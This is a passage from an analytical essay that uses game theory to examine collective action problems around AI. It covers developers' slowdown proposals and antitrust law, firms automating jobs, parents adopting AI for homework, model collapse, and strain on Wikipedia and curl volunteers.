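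Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. In effect he was describing a harmony game, in which safety is a private good and nobody needs an agreement. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for the July breach, which harmed outside companies, or for a catastrophe that would ruin people who had never bought the product. His view matters even if it is wrong, because one confident developer can be enough to keep the others racing, as in the example of Ann and Bob.

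The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even weaker evidence of cooperation, because it is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. A company that already planned to introduce the accord's controls and audits gave up nothing by signing, and a company without such plans faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. The accord could still help if it makes these checks normal across the industry.

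### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Anthropic went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for frontier developers and described what the company was already doing voluntarily. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

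Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the proposed law would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. The first 14 days are consistent with restraint that the company considers worthwhile whatever its rivals do. The additional 46 to 76 days are consistent with either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games a company could welcome a rule that binds everyone. They are also consistent with a company hoping that the rule will hurt its rivals more than it hurts the company.

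Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against reading much into the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and the company continued to release products. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, and attributed it to protecting the model from theft. Theft would hurt Anthropic itself, so the company might have waited even if it cared nothing about the public. But companies face legal penalties for lying in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real.

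Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement, but the company was also joining a set of share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence of whether investors saw restraint as good for business.

A better candidate for restraint that set a developer back came earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company sacrificed some of the advantage that developers compete for. However, the estimate is Amodei's own, and he gave it months later while defending the company's record.

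Amodei himself thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so a slowdown by the US alone would not be enough.

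### Who gains from a rule

A company may support regulation because it would slow down if others did, or because the rule would keep competitors out. Suppose compliance costs every developer 10. A newcomer that expected to earn 8 before that cost stays out, and an established company keeps customers worth 15 that the newcomer would have taken. After paying its own 10, the established company gains 5, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

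Critics see this motive in Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a pretext for a cartel. Amodei writes in his first essay that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage, which for a leading company means staying ahead.

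Some details of the proposals suggest that Anthropic wants more than protection from competitors. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to frontier companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and as wanting to leave states free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Still, a newcomer would face the full burden as soon as it came close to the frontier, which is when it would start to threaten the leaders. Anthropic could also want both safety and protection from competitors. If the danger is real, a rule that protects Anthropic's profits might still reduce it, so the motive alone does not settle whether the rule is good.

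### Why competition law stands in the way

A player in a stag hunt needs assurance about what the others will do, and an agreement is an obvious way to get it. But in the United States, companies that agree to slow down risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

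The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of this scheme.

| Version | Legal risk | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
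| Each company decides for itself | Low | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate | More |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | Most |

Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would make a pause more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The arrangements that would work best in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma are therefore the riskiest in court, and the safest arrangement works only if restraint is already in each company's interest.

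Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but companies would face years of litigation to find out and could owe triple damages if they lost.

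The first lawsuit came about a week after Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), relying on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their AI subscriptions less valuable. They accept that safety may require slower development, but object that the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Their case, like the evidence above, raises the question of whether the companies made an agreement, since companies that each slow down for their own reasons have not made one.

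Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance could cover research and warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but that statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

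Lawyers disagree about which safety agreements between AI companies are lawful. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together and treated any delay as a side effect. Competition law can also protect safety when companies agree to limit it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

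A statute would avoid most of these difficulties. Felstead writes that if Congress required frontier developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with its competitors. A statute with penalties could also work in a prisoner's dilemma, where permission to make an agreement would not be enough without a way to enforce it. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute.

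## Adopters: firms, families and the sources AI draws on

Firms and families that use AI can have collective action problems of their own, even if they have no say in how fast anyone develops it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves on wages, but the workers it lays off are also customers, who now have less to spend. The whole industry shares the lost sales, so each firm takes only part of the loss into account.

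Suppose five equal firms make the same product and pay workers 1 per task. AI can do a task for 0.7, so automating it saves s = 0.3. Workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a quarter of their wages through new work or benefits. Each automated task then costs the industry

ℓ = 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6

in sales, or 0.12 per firm. A firm that automates a task gains 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18 by its own choice. If all five firms automate everything, each saves 0.3 per task and loses 0.6 in sales, so each ends up 0.3 per task worse off.

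The four payoffs per task are T = 0.18, R = 0, P = −0.3 and S = −0.48, where S is the payoff to a firm that keeps its workers while the other four automate. This is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. With N firms and no adjustment costs, each firm automates if s > ℓ/N, and this leaves them all worse off if s < ℓ.

The model has the same form as the contribution game with 20 tokens. Leaving a task to a worker costs a firm 0.3 and returns 0.12 to each of the five firms. That is 40 cents on the dollar, the same return the four players got on their tokens. But here the total return is fixed, so each firm's share shrinks as the number of firms grows. With only two firms, a firm that automated a task would save 0.3 but lose 0.3 in sales, so it would gain nothing. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would not have it.

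The dilemma also depends on the price of AI. The table keeps five firms and ℓ = 0.6.

| Cost of AI per task | A firm's gain from its own choice | Each firm's gain if all automate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.02 | −0.5 | Harmony: nobody automates |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | −0.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.1 | Deadlock: all prefer to automate |

When AI is very cheap, the firms save more than they lose in sales. The workers still lose their wages, but the firms have no reason to want an agreement.

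A milder problem can remain if each further task is harder to automate than the last. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI costs 0.3 per task and each lost job removes 0.35 in sales. Firms in a very competitive industry then automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profits, which leaves their profits no higher than if none had automated.

### Where the lost spending goes

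The example assumes that workers spend 80% of their income on their own industry's products, which is unrealistic for most industries. Car workers, for instance, spend little of their pay on cars. If the figure were 5%, each automated task would reduce the industry's sales by less than 0.04, and the firms would all gain by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs buy less of everything. The example therefore makes more sense for a whole economy, where there are far more than five firms and each bears almost none of the loss it causes.

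In a whole economy, however, the money that firms save can still be spent. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, a firm's gain from automating a task would fall from 0.18 to 0.12, but the firm would still automate. The joint loss would grow from 0.3 to 0.6, because owners whose profits fall also spend less. The basic model also leaves out spending by the suppliers of software, chips and electricity, who receive the 0.7 that firms pay for AI. If they spend much of it on the firms' products, the loss of demand could be much smaller.

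In the basic model, firms produce the same amount as before and sell it at lower prices, which benefits customers whose income comes from elsewhere. The model includes the firms' lost revenue but not those customers' gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar gap when they consider AI that produces more than the workers it replaces.

The result is most sensitive to how quickly people find new work. If those who lost their jobs recovered 62.5% of their wages instead of 25%, ℓ would fall to 0.3 and the firms would lose nothing by automating together. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, each firm's automation would increase its rivals' sales. There would be no trap, and firms facing adjustment costs would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely soon, because people laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

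### A tax, a basic income or an agreement

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation can fully correct the problem. In the five-firm example, the tax would be 0.48 per automated task, equal to the loss a firm imposes on the other four. It would turn the firm's gain of 0.18 into a loss of 0.3, the same as the loss per task when all five automate.

They also conclude that a universal basic income would not change what firms do. Everyone would get the payment, whether or not they had lost a job, so it would raise a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm chose. Scott, who founded an organisation that campaigns for a basic income, accepts the paper's core idea but disputes this conclusion in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. The paper's conclusion covers only payments that don't depend on losing a job. Payments to people who have been laid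 off would reduce ℓ, and therefore the incentive to automate too much.

An agreement between firms might also work if they could see one another's decisions and reverse their own. With the payoffs above, grim trigger would sustain cooperation at a discount factor of only 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object that firms can't easily see how much a rival has automated, and that automation is expensive to undo. Both objections are plausible, but neither follows from the model, in which firms choose only once.

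### Little sign of the trap so far

More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and employers gave AI as a main reason in over half the cases, according to press reports that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. These layoffs aren't evidence of a trap, because firms would also cut jobs if automation made all of them richer. A firm that had hired too many people might also blame AI.

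In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their 2025 study of young workers. They estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. Falling profits across an industry in which many firms had replaced workers with AI would be better evidence for the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show.

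### Would users rather nobody used it?

Economists have more direct evidence about families, because they can ask people what they would do if others chose differently. The method comes from *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), which asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine whether they had to leave the platform and what they were paid.

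Each student answered for three situations. In the first, everybody else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, all of the participating students would leave together. The table shows current users' average answers, from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

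| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while the others stay | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when the others have an offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A company could cite the first row as proof that its users value the platform, but the last row suggests that they would be better off without it. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed for fear of missing out. By contrast, only 5% of map app users wanted to live in a world without those apps.

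These averages give rough values for the four payoffs. If a user's payoff is set at 0 when everyone leaves (R), then for TikTok it is −24 when everyone stays (P) and −79 for someone who leaves alone (S). It is 39 for someone who stays while the others leave (T), if everyone who gets an offer accepts it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because T > R > P > S. Instagram gives the same order, with T = 37, R = 0, P = −6 and S = −53.

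Some users behaved more like players in a stag hunt. The share of TikTok users who wanted money to leave fell from 92% to 72% when the others also had an offer, according to the 2024 version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. About a fifth of users therefore seemed willing to leave without payment if others were leaving too. The true share may be larger, because the students knew that some of the others would decline the offer.

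The students were not typical of all users. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the experiment. People who like a platform most may have been the least willing to risk losing it. Even among those who took part, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave, so a ban would make many people worse off.

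### Parents and AI for homework

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues applied the same idea to parents of teenagers in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), which PNAS published in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*. The two main experiments had 1,992 participants in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer.

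In the experiment with American parents in ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), each parent gave four answers, for situations in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average answer rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. Between 20% and 80%, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%.

Parents might pay more because they take other families' choices as a sign that the product is good. To test this, the researchers told some parents that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that about 80% did. Both groups rated the product about the same, which makes pressure to keep up the more likely explanation.

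The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning. Their willingness to pay barely changed, but 57% of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

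A collective action problem would produce this pattern, but the finding about willingness to pay is less general than it looks. In that experiment, the researchers had told all the parents that AI improves writing while students are using it. In the other main experiment, they did not tell parents this, and the warning reduced average willingness to pay by $4.22, or almost a fifth. Information about risks can therefore reduce demand, at least when parents have not just heard about the benefits.

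Among parents who wanted no student to use AI but let their own child use it, the most common reason was pressure to keep up, which about 20% mentioned. Others said that their child used AI only outside schoolwork, or that they could not control it.

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but some of their evidence points to a stag hunt. In a third experiment, with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if no other child in the class did. A parent in a prisoner's dilemma would allow it even then, to give the child an advantage. However, no money depended on the answer, and parents may have given the one that sounded more responsible.

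However, parents would pay about $17 on average for the subscription even when only 20% of other teenagers used AI. A parent who would pay this much and still prefers a ban looks more like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But the experiment did not include a situation in which no other teenager used AI.

The price of a subscription can decide which game families are in. Suppose it cost $20 and every parent had the average willingness to pay. Each would buy it only if more than about 34% of other teenagers used AI. This is a tipping point, and a class that started below it could stay there without a ban. If the subscription cost $10, every parent would buy it even if only 20% of other teenagers used AI. Free versions make the second case more realistic, since about 94% of the teenagers in the American experiment already used some AI tool.

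The results show that parents feel pressure from one another's choices and that many would like a common rule, but not whether the rule would need enforcement. If most parents are in a stag hunt, a class could agree not to use AI for homework and expect most families to keep to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, some parents would agree and then secretly let their children use it. A ban would also go against the wishes of the 43% who did not want one even after the warning.

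BFI's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) extends the argument to firms and countries that invest in AI for fear of falling behind, but its experiments provide no evidence about either. A firm can measure whether an investment pays, and it answers to shareholders, whereas a parent may worry about a child being left out.

### When AI use makes AI worse

Adopters may also harm one another by lowering the quality of the AI itself. When developers train a model on text that earlier models produced, the new model can lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) examine what happens if people ignore this effect when they choose whether to use AI.

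In their model, people work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report. Each can do their share by hand, use AI or do nothing. Work done by hand costs the worker c_h and is worth b/2 to each partner. Using AI costs less, c_a, and is worth a/2 to each. The more people use AI, the worse it gets:

a = b − mx,

where x is the share of people who use AI and m is the strength of model collapse.

Without AI, people do the work only if their own half of the benefit exceeds their cost, which means b > 2c_h. Suppose b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5. If everyone works by hand, each gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Someone who switches to AI saves 0.5 but loses mx/2 because the work is worse. The table shows the results.

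| Strength of collapse (m) | Share who end up using AI | Average payoff (2.5 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everyone | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | Everyone | 2.2 |
| 2 | Half | 2.25 |

In the first row, AI makes everyone better off and there is no trap. In the second, each person does better by using AI whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, people switch to AI until it is no better for them than working by hand, much as boats join an open-access fishery until fishing there is no longer profitable.

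Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare in cases like the third row, which arise when b > 2c_h and m > 2(c_h − c_a). This is because once people are indifferent between the two ways of working, nobody gains from the lower cost of AI, but everyone sometimes has a partner who uses it and so gets worse work than before.

They conclude that society would be better off without AI for such tasks. That is true if the only alternative is unlimited use. In the example with m = 2, the average payoff is 2.5 + 0.5x − 2x², where x is the share of people who use AI. The payoff is highest, at about 2.53, when an eighth of people use AI, compared with 2.5 when nobody does. As with the pasture, the model supports a limit on use more than a ban.

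In the model, by contrast, AI leaves people better off when it does work that they would not otherwise do. If b = 3.5, nobody works by hand, because each would spend 2 for a benefit of 1.75. With AI and weak collapse (m = 0.4), everyone contributes and gets 1.6 instead of nothing. Even with strong collapse (m = 2), a quarter of people use AI and the average payoff is 0.375. Baumann and colleagues give the example of automatic transcription, where one person's transcript saves a colleague from listening to the recording.

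They add that habits could spread from one kind of task to the other. Someone who uses AI to transcribe meetings may start using it to write articles too, a task where the model predicts a loss.

These results assume that AI work is never better than human work and always gets worse as AI use grows. So far, AI models have improved while AI-written text has spread across the internet. Model collapse could still be slowing that improvement, and developers can limit collapse by choosing their training data carefully. The results show what would follow if collapse were strong, but they don't establish that it is.

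### What copying uses up

Copying a text does not use it up. An AI company can download an encyclopedia article a thousand times and leave it intact for the next reader. But the copying can still deplete the resources people need to publish and maintain such texts.

| Resource | Does AI use deplete it? |
|---|---|
| Published text and code | No |
| Server capacity | Yes, while the requests last |
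| Volunteers' attention | Yes, for every report or contribution they check |
| The motive to contribute | Possibly, if fewer people visit or give credit |

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed most of the growth to programs collecting data for AI. Such programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they often request obscure pages that nearby servers have not stored.

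This is an externality, but it need not be a collective action problem among AI companies. Suppose ten companies each gain 3 by downloading a site, and each download costs the site 5. The site loses 50, but every company is better off than if none had downloaded it. If the site recovered its costs by charging all ten equally, they would be like the diners who split a bill. Each download would add only 0.5 to the company's own share, so all ten would download, and each would pay 5 for a gain of 3, a net loss of 2. Charging each company for its own downloads would solve this, as would sharing a single copy among all ten, at a total cost of 5.

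The motive to contribute is harder to measure. When someone asks an AI system a programming question privately, nobody else can find the answer later. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The declines were similar among experienced and inexperienced users, and the quality of posts did not change significantly, which suggests that the site lost more than repetitive questions, whose disappearance would matter little.

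The old answers remain available, so the loss falls on people who will need answers about new software. Each person who asks an AI system instead saves time and bears almost none of that loss, as in a public goods problem. People could still be better off overall if the AI answers are good enough, but the study did not measure this.

Attention is the clearest case of depletion, because an hour a volunteer spends on a false report can't be spent on anything else. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-written text. Only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Sending a report took little effort, while checking it could occupy three or four members of a small team for half an hour or more each.

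The project had been paying for valid reports, so a sender with a small chance of being right could still expect to gain. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the payments would stop. This reduced the incentive to send doubtful reports, but people who found real faults also lost the reward.

AI-assisted reports can also save volunteers' time. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, and the project made dozens of fixes as a result. Checking the list took time too, but everyone who uses curl benefited from the fixes.
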